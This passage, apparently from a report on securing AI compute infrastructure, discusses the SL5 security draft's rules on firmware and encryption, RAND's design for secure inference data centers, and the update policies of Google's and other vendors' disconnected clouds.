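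The draft leaves vendors more power over hardware. Accelerators in an enclave would accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and would check the signature with keys built in at the factory. This would stop an attacker who controls the server from installing false firmware, but it would also prevent the operator from writing or repairing the firmware. If someone stole the manufacturer's signing key, the operator would have to rely on the isolated network and its own inspection. Thiergart and colleagues include a general NIST rule that organisations assess every system before accepting or updating it, but their own guidance on that rule mentions only testing a sample of new accelerators.

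They also want developers to negotiate with chip makers while a chip is still being designed, because customers can't add security features later. The same contracts could cover updates. NIST's text on purchasing, which the draft incorporates, lists notice and timing of updates among the subjects a contract may address.

For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance per year of releasing an update that exposes traffic, and a separate 1% chance of releasing one that stops its device. If the suppliers fail independently, the results are:

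chance of exposed traffic = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

chance of a broken link = 1 − 0.99² = about 2%

The second device makes the link 100 times less likely to leak but about twice as likely to stop. Operators can reduce the risk of a stoppage by never updating both devices at once and by keeping a spare pair. Thiergart and colleagues list backup designs for such devices as an open question.

Threat data is another difficulty, because NIST's rule on malware protection, which also applies under the draft, calls for automatic updates under the organisation's own change-management rules. On a disconnected network, staff would have to carry the data in first. An internal server could then distribute it automatically in rings, and the operator would choose the delay.

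The draft is meant for a developer that uses its best models internally, for example to automate AI research, and it allows no publicly accessible systems. In the reference cluster, the 900 training servers could move into an enclave, but the 100 that answer users could not. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses this problem with a design for purpose-built SL5 sites that run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Mathematical proofs would check the rules for exchanges between the parts.

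None of this is an established standard yet. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a separate framework from the US government's AI standards center. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't bring developers to this level.

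### Clouds that run without a connection

An operator that wants cloud services without a live link to the vendor can buy a disconnected cloud. Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, for example, comes as racks of equipment for the customer's site. Google says the system never needs to connect to the internet or to Google's public cloud, even for management.

Google therefore can't push an update to it. Google's *Software support and deprecation policy* assigns updates to "Infrastructure Operators", the staff who run the installation. A customer should check who employs them, because the right to approve updates is worth less if a contractor holds it. The customer's platform administrators must give the operators maintenance windows.

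The deadlines are surprisingly short:

| Days after Google publishes a minor version | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| 60 | Staff should have installed it |
| 120 | Last date, unless Google directs otherwise |
| 365 | Google's support for the version ends |

Staff can go straight to the latest patch, but they have to install every minor version in turn. The year of support starts when Google publishes a version, so a customer that installs it on day 120 has about eight months left.

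On paper, this allows less delay than the 14 months that GKE customers get on the Regular channel. But at the deadline GKE carries out the upgrade itself, while a disconnected customer that misses its date presumably keeps running and risks losing patches and support. The disconnected customer has more usable control in an emergency, such as when a training run is a week from finishing, but it can't plan to stay behind for long. Google also reserves the right to ask customers to move to a newer version when it can't fix a critical flaw in an old one.

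Customers can read about some faults before they install an update. Google's (2026) notes for version 1.16.2, published on 27 July, list a bug that can cause a Kubernetes cluster to get stuck while being deleted. A customer that often deletes clusters could wait for the next patch.

A disconnected customer still gets a fair range of services, including GPUs, Google's AI models, a database for AI applications and common open-source tools. It probably can't rent extra machines at short notice, because it has only the racks on its site. Threat data and new models arrive only when staff bring them in, and Google's engineers can't log in from outside to help with a fault. For the reference cluster, a product like this looks better suited to the 100 servers used for serving than to the 900 used for training.

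Amazon and Microsoft have also built disconnected clouds, including regions for classified US government work. The provider still runs the shared systems in those regions, so a customer there probably has little more say over updates than an ordinary cloud customer, despite being cut off from the internet. Microsoft also offers a disconnected form of Azure Local, which runs some Azure services on hardware at the customer's site. Before choosing any of these products, an operator should ask who installs updates, how long they can be delayed and whether it can skip versions.
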